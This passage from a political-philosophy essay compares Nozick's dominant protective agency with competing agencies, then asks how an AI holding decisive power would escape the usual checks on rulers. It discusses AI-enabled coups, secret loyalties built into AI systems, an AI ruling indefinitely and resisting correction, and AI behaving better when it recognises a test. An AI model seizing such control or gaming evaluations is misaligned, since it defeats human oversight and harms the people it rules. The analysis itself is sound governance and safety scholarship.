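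Nozick could answer that the clients bought the prohibition on other people's risky enforcement. He imagines agencies selling one policy that includes this protection and another that doesn't, and expects almost everyone to choose the first despite its extra cost. That answer works for a client who knew what she was buying, but less well for one who joined when rivals were strong and later lost them because of what her neighbours bought. A defender could add that the compensation principle covers people whom the agency forbids to act, and that losing a useful competitor is a different kind of loss. If she does have a claim to compensation, Nozick's usual remedy of protection by the dominant agency won't meet it, because she has lost a safeguard against that agency.

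### A monopoly that judges its own case

Individualist anarchists see little merit in private protection without competition. Long applies the ordinary economic case against monopoly to law. A firm that keeps its customers by force lacks both the information and the incentive to serve them fairly and cheaply, and he sees no reason to exempt courts and police.

Long adds that a monopoly on law has to judge complaints against itself. He thinks separate branches of government help somewhat, but asks whether anyone would trust IBM's legal division to judge a complaint against its marketing division. Under competition, legal institutions can correct one another, so nobody needs a final judge whom no one else can judge.

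Childs points out that Nozick's state began as a private firm, and that nothing in Nozick's account changes who owns it once competition has gone. Its only constitution is its contracts with clients, and it alone interprets them in a dispute. Clients have no vote and no separation of powers to protect them. Childs contrasts this with the limited government that the novelist Ayn Rand proposed, which he likens to a consumers' cooperative because the people under it can vote. He adds that careful trials are expensive, so a firm without competitors has a reason to become careless, and it will be the only judge of whether it has.

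Murray Rothbard makes a related point about force in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, republished by Mises Daily. If one agency among many turns on people, other agencies can fight it on behalf of their clients, but he asks who will protect anyone against a state. He thinks the risk of state tyranny is far greater than the risk from one or two competing agencies with unreliable procedures. His evidence is the long record of crimes by states, which shows what monopolists of force can do but not how a world of private firms with the same weapons would have compared.

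Nozick himself recognises part of what people lose under a single system. He explains why a state should forbid double jeopardy, which means trying someone again for the same offence. Because one conviction settles the matter, a prosecutor with unlimited attempts would eventually win by luck, and the person convicted would have little recourse. In a state of nature, Nozick says, the decision of a victim's agency does not settle the matter for everyone, and a person who thinks it unjust still has recourse. Much of that recourse disappears once the dominant agency can enforce its verdicts against all resistance.

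### What happens when competition returns

Childs argues that Nozick's minimal state would not last if it respected people's rights. He runs Nozick's story backwards:

1. A new agency copies the state's procedures and lets state officials observe its trials. The state cannot call the newcomer riskier than itself. If the procedures are too risky for the newcomer, they are too risky for the state, and others may prohibit the state's activities with compensation.
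2. The newcomer can charge less, because it does not have to protect non-clients for free or pay for watching a competitor.
3. Only a moral duty makes the state protect those non-clients, so it is likely to stop when a cheaper rival puts it under pressure. They then sign up with the newcomer, and the minimal state is back to being an ultraminimal one.
4. Other firms follow and build good records. The state stops watching them and settles for cheaper agreements. Its managers have grown complacent without competition, and it ends as one agency among many or disappears.

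Suppose protecting each of a town's 100 people costs 10, and 80 pay while the other 20 are protected for free. The state has to charge each payer 12.50, or 13.75 if it also spends 100 on watching a new competing agency that charges only 10. Ending the free protection lowers the state's price to 11.25, and it can match the competitor's price only if it also stops the watching.

Childs also thinks the duty to compensate could ruin the state even without a newcomer. Free protection raises the price for those who pay, so more of them would rather leave and qualify for compensation, which raises the price again. If ten of the 80 payers stopped paying but still received full protection, the other 70 would each owe about 14.29 before any spending on surveillance.

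Nozick anticipated something like this. His agency compensates only people who would be disadvantaged by buying protection, asks them to contribute what they can spare, and protects them only against its paying clients. Someone who stops paying therefore loses protection against everyone else who doesn't pay, so paying becomes more attractive as the number of non-payers grows. This is a fair answer to the spiral, but it doesn't address a newcomer that offers full protection at a lower price.

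Cofone argues that Childs overestimates the cost of free protection. A guard who watches houses 1, 3, 4 and 6 also watches houses 2 and 5, so protecting people who don't pay adds little cost. In the example, if the 20 non-payers cost nothing extra, the state can charge 10 before it spends anything on surveillance. Cofone's argument works for patrols and for locking up a serial killer, but less well for trials and investigations, because each additional case takes more time.

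Cofone also denies that the newcomer could exist. He says that a minimal state has a monopoly on force, and that a second enforcer in the same territory is a risk in itself, however good its procedures. This goes further than Nozick, who lets the dominant agency prohibit bad procedures but not competition. If the dominant agency could prohibit a rival simply for being a second enforcer, the right to join a competitor would mean little.

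Nozick's own account of dominance supports a better reply to Childs: a small newcomer offers weaker protection, and its lower price may not make up for that. Childs avoids this problem by assuming that the state accepts the newcomer's procedures and eventually reaches agreements with its rivals. But if those agreements set up common courts, Nozick would count the agencies as one federation. Childs's network of competitors could therefore be much the same arrangement as Nozick's state.

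The important question for a client is whether one court makes the final ruling in every dispute. Childs says agencies could choose arbitrators case by case, perhaps by drawing names from a hat, and would need no permanent court of appeal. If a client can change who judges her next dispute by changing agency, exit gives her a protection she wouldn't have under a fixed common court.

Childs later turned against anarchism. In *Anarchist Illusions* (1994), a fragment that his editor published after his death, he calls it "incoherent and even dangerous to the libertarian movement". The fragment stops before he refutes his earlier arguments, so they still have to be judged on their merits. His editor recalls him saying that the hostage crisis in Iran was a turning point, because there was nobody to negotiate with for the hostages' release. This is a real drawback of having many enforcers, because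 a person may sometimes need an authority that can make commitments on everyone else's behalf, and being able to switch agencies doesn't provide one.

### Power that nobody is using

The anarchists' case against monopoly is mostly about what a monopolist will do. Some philosophers object to the power even if its holder never misuses it. Philip Pettit says that one party dominates another if it can interfere in some of the other's choices, at will and with impunity. A slave with a kind master is still unfree by this standard, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

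Taylor's *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) uses this idea to defend competition. His example is the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, which dominated the labour market of Butte, Montana, for much of its history. An employer with no competitors may pay more than it has to, but Taylor regards this as a form of charity, because the workers have no other employer to turn to if it stops. Where there are many employers and workers can easily leave, a firm that pays too little loses its workers, so it can't mistreat them at will.

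Taylor also thinks that exit can make another person's discretion acceptable. A diner who orders the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant lets the chef decide what she eats. The chef doesn't dominate her, because she could have ordered from a set menu, gone to another restaurant or eaten at home. They also both understand that the chef's discretion has limits, and serving her a burrito would overstep them. A client might likewise let a protective agency decide how to investigate a burglary, as long as she can switch to another agency and the agency stays within the terms she accepted.

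Pettit is less enthusiastic about markets. Taylor reports that he recommends "complacency" towards idealised market exchange and at one point calls the economists' case for competition a "sort of magic". But the two agree on a good deal. Pettit accepts that in a well-functioning labour market nobody would be at the mercy of a particular employer, and he favours laws against monopolies and a basic income that would let workers leave a job. They differ more over how far competition can replace rules and public oversight.

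Pincione (2010), in *The Constitution of Nondomination*, trusts markets more than Pettit does. He argues that dispersed economic power prevents domination and that free entry helps to disperse it. A new supplier gives customers the legal power to buy elsewhere, which is more than a better chance of being treated well. Pincione doubts that the state is better placed to disperse power, because whoever interprets the rules for doing so has discretion, which is itself a source of domination.

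These arguments explain why a client might object to a powerful agency that has never harmed her. They support a market in protection less than Taylor's examples suggest. Taylor says that no firm in a perfectly competitive market has the power to set a price. Protective agencies, however, have guns and prisons, and often the only thing that holds one back is another agency that has them too. Pettit calls this strategy reciprocal power, and thinks it can reduce domination but never eliminate it.

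Taylor also expects a state to break up cartels and help people pay for exit. Pincione relies on constitutional rules for political decisions. A market in protection would have to provide such supports for itself. If agencies formed a cartel, a separate competition authority could break it up only if a stronger body were ready to enforce the order, and that body would itself be an agency clients couldn't easily leave.

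### Finding out what good protection is

The economist Friedrich Hayek described competition as a discovery procedure. Nobody knows beforehand which products and methods will work best, so firms try different ones and learn from what customers choose. Hayek still wanted the state to provide law. Edward Stringham and Todd Zywicki argue in *Hayekian Anarchism* (2011) that his reasoning should have led him to favour competition in law too, because judges also have to discover which rules suit the people who live under them, and they need competitors to expose their mistakes.

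Rothbard applies the point to how much protection a society should buy. It could provide each person with a tank and an armed guard, or one policeman and one judge for the whole country. Customers' spending helps determine how much of other goods is produced, but he sees no such criterion in a minimal state. He overstates the problem, since a state can at least count crimes and ask people whether they feel safe. But neither measure shows how much of their own money people would pay for another patrol.

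Long quotes the economist David Friedman on the difficulty of judging a monopoly by its results. A buyer in 1968 could compare a Ford with a Chrysler and a Volkswagen, but nobody can ever compare the American government elected that year with the ones the losing candidates would have formed. A client of a dominant agency has the same problem. If her agency solves 60% of burglaries, she may not know whether that is good without another agency in the area to compare it with.

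Long's example of discovery is the Law Merchant, a body of commercial law that traders from several countries developed because national courts often wouldn't uphold contracts made abroad. The merchants set up their own courts, which could enforce their rulings only by boycott. The case suggests that people can find workable rules without a monopoly lawmaker. It is weaker evidence for competing police forces, because a trader who lost in a merchants' court faced losing business, and no rival court sent men to defend him.

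Nozick gives this view some support when he says that nobody has fully stated libertarian principles and that libertarians disagree about matters as basic as copyright and patents. A single enforcer has to act on one answer, perhaps before anyone knows which is best. But Nozick also uses this disagreement to show why even two well-meaning agencies might fight. If one tries to stop a printer from copying a book and the other defends him, the printer can't follow both rules while people wait to see which works better.

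Competition also reveals only what clients want to buy. This helps agencies choose the right number of patrols, because clients both pay for patrols and benefit from them. But it is a poor guide to treating the people clients accuse fairly, because harsher interrogations may attract clients.

A monopoly can also experiment, for instance by using different procedures in different districts. But it can't easily reproduce an outsider's freedom to try something the monopoly's managers think is foolish. That freedom depends on new agencies being able to enter as well as on clients being able to leave, since leaving reveals little if every agency does the same thing.

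### Four agencies

The table applies each concern to four hypothetical agencies to show where these views differ. An agency is just if it respects the rights of both clients and outsiders, and a client has exit if another agency is willing and able to protect her.

| Agency | Rights | Incentives | Domination | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just, with exit | No complaint | Rivals give it a reason to stay just | The client does not depend on its goodwill | The client can compare it with others |
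| Just, without exit | No complaint, if it became dominant rightfully | Its good conduct may not last | The client depends on its goodwill | Better methods may go untried |
| Abusive, with exit | It violates rights, and leaving does not undo this | It may lose the clients it abuses | Its hold over clients is weaker | Clients can see that others do better |
| Abusive, without exit | It violates rights | This is what a monopoly has reason to do | The client is at its mercy | Clients may take the abuse for normal practice |

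The case of an abusive agency that clients can leave shows why the rights view can't be dismissed. If the agency imprisons an innocent person for a year, changing agencies afterwards does not give her the year back. If it abuses only outsiders, its clients may be delighted with it. An agency's popularity is evidence that its clients like what they get, but Nozick can accept this and still deny that popularity shows the agency is just.

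Opinions differ most about an agency that treats its clients justly but that they cannot leave. Nozick's argument about rights implies that a client who loses her last good alternative has lost only a convenience, as long as nobody took it from her wrongfully. Childs, Rothbard and Long would say that she has lost her reason to expect good treatment to continue. For Taylor and Pettit, she has already lost some freedom if her good treatment depends on the agency's will. On the Hayekian view, she and the agency have both lost a way to find out whether its service could be better.

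Suppose she knows that the agency will always be just. The worry about incentives mostly disappears, although Childs and Rothbard would still object if the agency used force against peaceful competitors. Pettit's worry about domination remains unless something beyond the agency's control keeps it just, because the agency could otherwise abuse her even if it never chooses to. The problem of discovery also remains, because an agency can respect everyone's rights and still spend twice as much as it needs to on patrols.

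Real clients don't have that certainty, so exit is valuable to them as insurance. In the earlier calculation, a client with a good alternative would tolerate mistreatment of up to 13, and a client without one up to 88. Suppose any agency has a probability *q* of turning abusive, and an abusive agency mistreats a client as much as she will tolerate. Suppose also that rivalry leaves her worse off by 5, through duplicated courts and occasional fighting. Her expected loss is then 5 + 13*q* with rivals and 88*q* without them, so she is better off with rivals if *q* is above 5/75, or about 7%. If the loss from rivalry is 30 instead, *q* has to be above 40%.

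Nozick's defenders can therefore accept that exit has benefits and still think the harms outweigh them. Like Long, Rothbard replies that the cost of fighting would push agencies into arbitration. He also accuses Nozick of contradicting himself, arguing that good-faith agencies would not attack each other and that at least one side in any battle must be an aggressor. This accusation is weaker than the economic point, because two honest agencies can disagree about who committed a burglary and each believe it is defending an innocent person.

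Nozick says that people who prefer peace to enforcing their own view of right would unite in one state. He adds that if they really have that preference, their agencies won't fight either, which partly helps Rothbard's case. The harm from rivalry between agencies thus depends on how often clients would rather fight than accept a verdict they think is wrong, and neither Nozick nor Rothbard estimates how often that is.

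Nozick doesn't answer Childs or Rothbard by pointing out that states also lack strong counterweights, since both men reject states as well as his agency. A supporter of constitutional democracy can also reply to Nozick, because voters and independent courts provide some check on a state, and the agency in his story need not have either.

Much of the appeal of Nozick's starting point comes from clients having good alternatives, though his argument can be valid without them. At the start, a client doesn't have to trust her agency very far, because others are competing for her business. By the end, she has to rely on its good faith for almost everything, and Nozick assumes that good faith without giving her a way to secure it.

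## What changes when the single agency is an AI with decisive power?

Most people already live under a monopoly of force. A citizen of France or Japan can't hire a rival police force, and if the courts rule against her, no other agency will defend her against the bailiffs. She has no freedom to change enforcer, but other checks restrain her state, and an AI monopolist could remove them. These are the counterweights that Nozick asked about but never listed. People can leave the country, foreign states can intervene, soldiers can refuse to shoot, workers can strike, crowds can revolt, and rulers eventually die.

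How many of these checks disappear depends on how strong the AI is. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder take over the world. The holder could be an AI, or a government or company that controls one. An AI with this advantage could become a singleton, though it might choose not to. An AI could keep a monopoly over a single territory with a smaller lead, since holding one territory against every rival is easier than conquering them all.

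It also matters whether people direct the AI. If a small group controlled an AI that nobody else could resist, outsiders would be about as helpless as under an AI that ruled for itself, but the members of the group could quarrel, change their minds or die.

| Check | How it restrains a human state | When it would restrain an AI monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Emigration | The state loses workers and taxpayers | People have somewhere to go, the AI lets them leave, and it wants them to stay |
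| Foreign states | They can invade, arm its opponents or stop trading | They control something it needs and can't seize or make |
| Officials and soldiers | They can refuse orders | It still needs people to carry out its orders |
| Taxes and labour | People can stop working or paying | People produce something it can't get without them |
| Revolt | It may bring down the government | People can damage something it values, even though they can't defeat it |
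| Death or replacement of rulers | A successor may reverse bad policies | Its goals change for the better |

### Emigration and foreign states

Emigration lets people escape a bad government and deprives it of their work and taxes. Under an AI monopolist, people might still be able to escape but lose this leverage. If the AI rules one territory and lets people go, they can save themselves as long as another country takes them in. But if machines do most of the work, the AI loses little when people leave, so it has little reason to treat those who stay any better. In Thompson's model, too, flight restrains an AI only because the AI wants what people produce.

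An AI that doesn't need human workers has less reason to stop them from leaving. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because it was losing workers it couldn't spare. An AI monopolist might be more willing to let people leave, unless it expected them to help its enemies. But if it ruled the whole world, they would have nowhere to go.

Foreign armies sometimes remove tyrants, as Tanzania's did when it drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, but no army could remove an AI monopolist. Foreign governments might still influence it if, for example, they owned the only factories that could make its chips and were willing to destroy them rather than surrender them. That influence would last until the AI learned to make its own chips, and an AI so dependent on foreigners would barely count as a monopolist.

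Before any monopoly exists, rivalry between states can weaken the other checks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a state that relies on people for defence and administration may fall behind states that hand more power to AI. Suppose two hostile countries both keep human officers in charge of their weapons, partly to protect citizens from their own governments. If AI commanders would defeat human ones in a war, each country has a reason to replace its officers before the other does. Once both have done so, neither has gained an advantage over the other, but their citizens have lost a safeguard. Everyone can foresee this result and still have a reason to contribute to it, as in Nozick's account of how people join the dominant agency.

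### Officials and soldiers who refuse orders

Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. This restrains the government in two ways. It can't do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

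Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, but that AI able to replace soldiers and officials could let a handful of people manage without them. Leaders could deploy AI that is loyal to them personally. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then use. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

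The fewer people a coup depends on, the more likely it is that all of them will obey. As a rough illustration, suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If AI cuts the number to three, the chance rises to 73%. Real commanders watch one another and tend to obey or refuse together, so the actual gap would be smaller. But copies of a single AI model are likely to be more alike than any group of officers, so if one copy will carry out an order, the rest probably will too.

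AI soldiers might also refuse orders. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that AI agents may have goals of their own, which could put them in conflict with the leaders who rely on them. A dictator would then have to bargain with his AIs, much as earlier dictators had to keep their generals content. Ordinary people would benefit only if the AIs shared their objections. If an AI ruled for itself, the soldiers could be copies of the ruler.

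This check therefore survives only if enforcement still needs a person somewhere, and the AI can't deceive, coerce or replace that person.

### Taxes and labour

States also have a reason to look after people whose work and taxes they need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive to their citizens. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Some autocracies that invested in education for economic reasons became democracies about two generations later, including South Korea and Taiwan.

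Labour has earned about 60% of American national income for more than a century. If a tenth of the workforce goes on strike, roughly 6% of national income is at stake. If AI takes over most work and labour's share falls to 5%, the same strike would put about 0.5% at stake. The estimate is crude, because a few workers in a critical job can stop much more than they earn. But an employer or ruler would presumably automate those jobs first.

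Kulveit and colleagues call the wider process gradual disempowerment. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another, even if no AI plans to take power. This check could therefore fail long before any AI held decisive power. A government could keep people fed by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

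Their evidence includes "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work the comparison draws on, was describing only states that earn their money from abroad and need few people to collect it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still need the owners to pay, and they could threaten to halt production. Goldstein and Salib also cite Norway, which has plenty of oil and a responsive government.

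This is a good reply as long as many citizens own AI and the state can't easily take it from them. An AI monopolist doesn't need anyone to pay taxes, because it can run the machines itself. Owners who threaten to switch off the machines are also threatening the only enforcer of their property rights. Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy might work very differently if a government owned a single dominant AI.

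Dependence on human labour may also last longer than accounts of gradual disempowerment suggest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these accounts, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while machines still couldn't repair power lines, the people who could repair them would keep real leverage, though they might use it mainly for themselves.

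### Revolt

The threat of a revolt can restrain a ruler even if the revolt might fail. Suppose a successful revolt would bring the population 100 units of benefit, and any attempt would do it 20 units of harm. With a 50% chance of success, revolting is worth 50 − 20 = 30, so a ruler who wants to prevent it has to offer concessions worth at least 30. With a 10% chance, revolting is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the ruler doesn't have to offer anything.

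The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used a model of this kind to explain why elites grant the vote, and Goldstein and Salib rely on it in their case for democracy. When the danger of revolt is high, the rich want to promise the poor a share of their wealth. The poor don't believe them, because the rich can break the promise once the danger has passed. Granting the vote makes the promise believable, because taking the vote away requires broad consent or a coup. But this protection also weakens if AI makes coups easier, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect.

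Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to let governments predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on them. Goldstein and Salib answer that technology may also make powerful weapons available to ordinary people, so that leaders have more to fear than they do today. Both could be right at different times, since governments might lose an advantage when a cheap new weapon spreads.

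A revolt against an AI monopolist cannot succeed, by definition. Cheap weapons are therefore a reason to doubt that a monopoly would form or last, but they can't bring victory while one lasts. People might still be able to do damage. If they could wreck power stations that the AI needed for a year, it would have a reason to avoid provoking them even though it would win any fight. This works only if they can reach something valuable that the AI can neither guard nor quickly replace.

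### Rulers who don't die

Even under the worst human governments, people can hope to outlive the ruler. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. An AI with backups could rule indefinitely. Its goals might change by accident or because it modifies itself, but its subjects would have no reason to expect the change to help them.

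A human dictator with an AI enforcer would still die, but the death might change little if the AI kept carrying out the dictator's instructions. Goldstein and Salib argue that elections will matter more because bad policies could last much longer under rulers who live for a very long time.

Permanence would be an advantage if the AI were just and stayed that way. People would avoid wars of succession and the risk that a good ruler's heir rules badly. But they would have to be right about the AI from the beginning, since nothing would remove it if they were wrong.

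### A superintelligent authority with limited powers

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, assesses a much milder arrangement than an AI monopoly. A superintelligent system has authority over one area, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties. Human institutions decide everything else, have the legal power to suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. Even so, it fails four of six tests for reasons Rost calls structural, meaning they arise from the gap in ability between the system and humans and persist however people build the system.

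| Dimension | What Rost asks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure, because its reasoning may be beyond human understanding |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure, because it has the capacity to override them |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't handle? | Structural failure, because it does almost everything better and its remit tends to grow |
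| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Structural failure, because too much depends on one system |
| Accountability | Can people make it justify its actions, and penalise it? | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |

Rost thinks better institutions might solve the problems of subsidiarity and resilience. For example, independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the system's mandate. The mandate might still grow with everyone's consent, since legislatures that saw the system succeed in one area could vote to give it another. The system might also exceed its mandate in a crisis, and people would be inclined to approve afterwards if it had helped.

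Rost argues that political theory is inadequate on legitimacy and non-domination because it has always assumed that rulers and subjects think in broadly similar ways. A patient reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but a superintelligence might reason in ways that nobody could follow even with full access to its workings. Reformers can remedy domination by replacing officials and rewriting mandates, but these reforms don't remove a danger that comes from the gap in ability between ruler and subjects.

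Incomprehensible reasoning would be a smaller problem in a minimal state than in the arrangement Rost describes. People can check for themselves whether a man stole a bicycle, so an AI court could give its reasons in terms they understand. The problem is worse when the AI forbids something because of a risk that only it can estimate, such as a biology experiment that it expects to start an epidemic. Incomprehensible reasoning matters on Nozick's view too, because he holds that a person facing punishment has a right to information showing that the procedure is reliable and fair. An AI might meet this requirement with a record of correct verdicts, if somebody other than the AI could tell which were correct.

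Rost observes that safeguards that normally work independently can fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer to legislators, who can change its leadership. But when overseers can't judge an institution's work at all, they can't interpret its explanations, question it effectively or know when to punish it. The checks on a state can also fail together. Strikes, tax resistance and soldiers' refusals all work because the ruler needs people, so an AI that stops needing them escapes all three.

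Rost anticipates the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail a test drawn from democratic theory, and replies that the same six dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions, including central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the test can distinguish between institutions, but the result on non-domination still follows almost directly from the assumption that the AI is far more capable than its overseers. Nozick would also reject some of the standards, since he judges a state by whether it respects rights and how it came to power. He has no objection in principle to a central authority doing what a village could do.

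An AI monopolist would be harder to correct than Rost's limited authority. In Rost's case, people at least have a legal power to dissolve the system's role. An AI monopolist can ignore any such decision, so people can correct it only if it lets them.

### Would an early lead wear away?

Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democratic government to break up concentrated power, as they have before. Marx looked at early industry and predicted that wealth would concentrate until capitalism collapsed. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie did gain enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib give three reasons why such leads fade:

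- Owners sell resources to people who can make better use of them.
- High prices encourage others to invent substitutes.
- Governments can break up firms that become too powerful.

All three depend on someone other than the dominant firm to enforce the rules. A buyer needs a court that will hold the seller to the contract. An inventor needs to know that the firm she threatens can't seize her workshop. Standard Oil broke up after the Supreme Court ordered it to in 1911, because the company could not defy the federal government. If it had also run the police and the courts, it could have ignored the order or never faced one.

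The same difficulty affects their answer to a private AI monopoly. They argue that if one company owned all the AI labour in a democracy, voters could easily take its wealth or regulate it heavily. They could if the police obeyed the government, but if the company's AI ran the police, voters would have nobody to enforce the laws they passed.

Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore mainly about whether a monopoly would arise. They say that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and they see no obvious path to it from a liberal democracy. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. The historical record is reassuring about the whole world, but less so about a single territory, where states routinely hold military dominance. It also comes from a time when every army consisted of people who could refuse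 to fight, and AI might change that.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when a lead in AI fades and when it reinforces itself. In the model, two economies compete, and one starts with better AI, wider use of it, and more advanced hardware. Imitation and other forces shrink these gaps. But better AI encourages wider use, developers learn from that use how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

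A simplified version shows that a lead can shrink or grow depending on how much quality and use reinforce each other. Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead in both. Each year, each lead loses 20% of its own size and gains 10% of the other's. Both then shrink by 10% a year and stand at about 35 after ten years. If each gains 30% of the other instead, both grow by 10% a year and reach about 259. Both cases start with the same leads and the same 20% loss, so an observer who knows only who is ahead and by how much can't tell which case applies.

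Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found both patterns. In one scenario, the AI was only about as productive as a person, and any lead would have faded quickly by itself. But the gap from a six-month head start still grew over 20 years, because learning from use was strong enough. So lasting dominance doesn't require an AI that rapidly improves itself. The follower could do more about the gap by acting while it was small.

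These simulations weaken the assumption that competition always erodes a lead, but they don't show how likely dominance is. Many of the ranges are guesses, as Sytsma acknowledges, because nothing like this technology has existed before. The model also leaves out misuse and loss of control. A leader that could seize its rival's data centres wouldn't have to wait for its economic lead to grow. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and democratic institutions break down with it.

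### Competition between developers in 2026

An AI monopoly is still hypothetical in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have leading models that are close in ability, and none of these companies governs a territory. The police, courts and armies of the countries where they operate still consist mostly of people. Sytsma argues that a close race offers only limited reassurance, because even a modest lead can grow if the feedback is strong enough.

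Competition between AI companies also protects people much less than competition between protective agencies would. Someone who dislikes one company's chatbot can switch to another the same day, and she can do so safely because a separate enforcer protects her from both companies, but switching chatbots doesn't let her change that enforcer.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. A person might choose freely among ten AI assistants but have no influence over the AI that decides whom the police investigate.

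If several companies sell AI to police forces, the government is the customer who can leave. It can drop a supplier whose system makes too many mistakes, which may help the public. It can also replace a system that refuses to track peaceful protesters with a competitor's system that will.

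## Could audits replace the judgement of clients who can leave?

A government can drop a police AI for making too many mistakes only if somebody finds the mistakes. A client who can leave her protective agency can judge her treatment herself and take her fees elsewhere. If there is no other agency, an auditor could do part of this for her by checking the enforcer's conduct against a standard. But the auditor has to learn about her treatment from records and interviews, and usually depends on someone else to act on the findings.

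| Task | Clients who can leave | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Detect mistreatment | Each knows her own case but little about other people's | They can compare thousands of cases, if the enforcer opens its records |
| Penalise it | They stop paying | They report to somebody who can fine, restrict or replace the enforcer |
| Let the individual escape it | They join another agency | They can recommend a prisoner's release but can't order it |
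| Resist it by force | Their new agency defends them | They have no force of their own |

Auditors can detect wrongdoing better than clients can. An agency that wrongly convicts one client in a hundred may lose few of the others. Suppose it decides 10,000 cases a year, 100 of them wrongly, and auditors retry 300 chosen at random. They have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the wrongful convictions. They can also examine cases involving outsiders, whom the agency's clients may be happy to see cheated. Random checks do much worse against rare abuse. If the agency frames a single critic, the same auditors have a 3% chance of picking her case, so they will probably discover the abuse only if somebody complains.

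### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors sometimes fail to report what they find, or don't check at all. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a firm that the plant chose and paid. Although an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

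The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements.
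- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new system cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began.

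Much of the trouble here came from the plants' freedom to leave their auditors. A plant that disliked its auditor's report could hire a more lenient firm next time, so auditors competed to be lenient. The new system took that freedom away. An enforcer that can dismiss its auditor will likewise get the audits it wants, so anyone designing audits of an enforcer has to ask who holds that power.

More honest reports also led some plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system than in the comparison group, although a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases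 where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have cut pollution mainly when an accurate report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

### Inspecting an AI that enforces the law

An auditor in Gujarat needed testing equipment and access to the plant to check its smoke and waste water, but an auditor of an enforcing AI would need far more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors of leading AI developers access to the insides of models, training processes, governance records and staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also wants investigators of serious incidents to run the models themselves and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If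 the AI ran courts and prisons, auditors would also need its case files and private interviews with prisoners.

The enforcer also has to let the auditors in. Around 30% of the plants in Gujarat filed no audit in a given year, even though the penalty could include closure. Plants also knew when the auditors were coming, so they could have run their filters properly just for that day. An AI might likewise behave better when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on studying the insides of models, uses Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude model as a case study. Surprise visits are a good remedy for a factory, but an AI that runs a country's surveillance cameras would know that inspectors were on their way.

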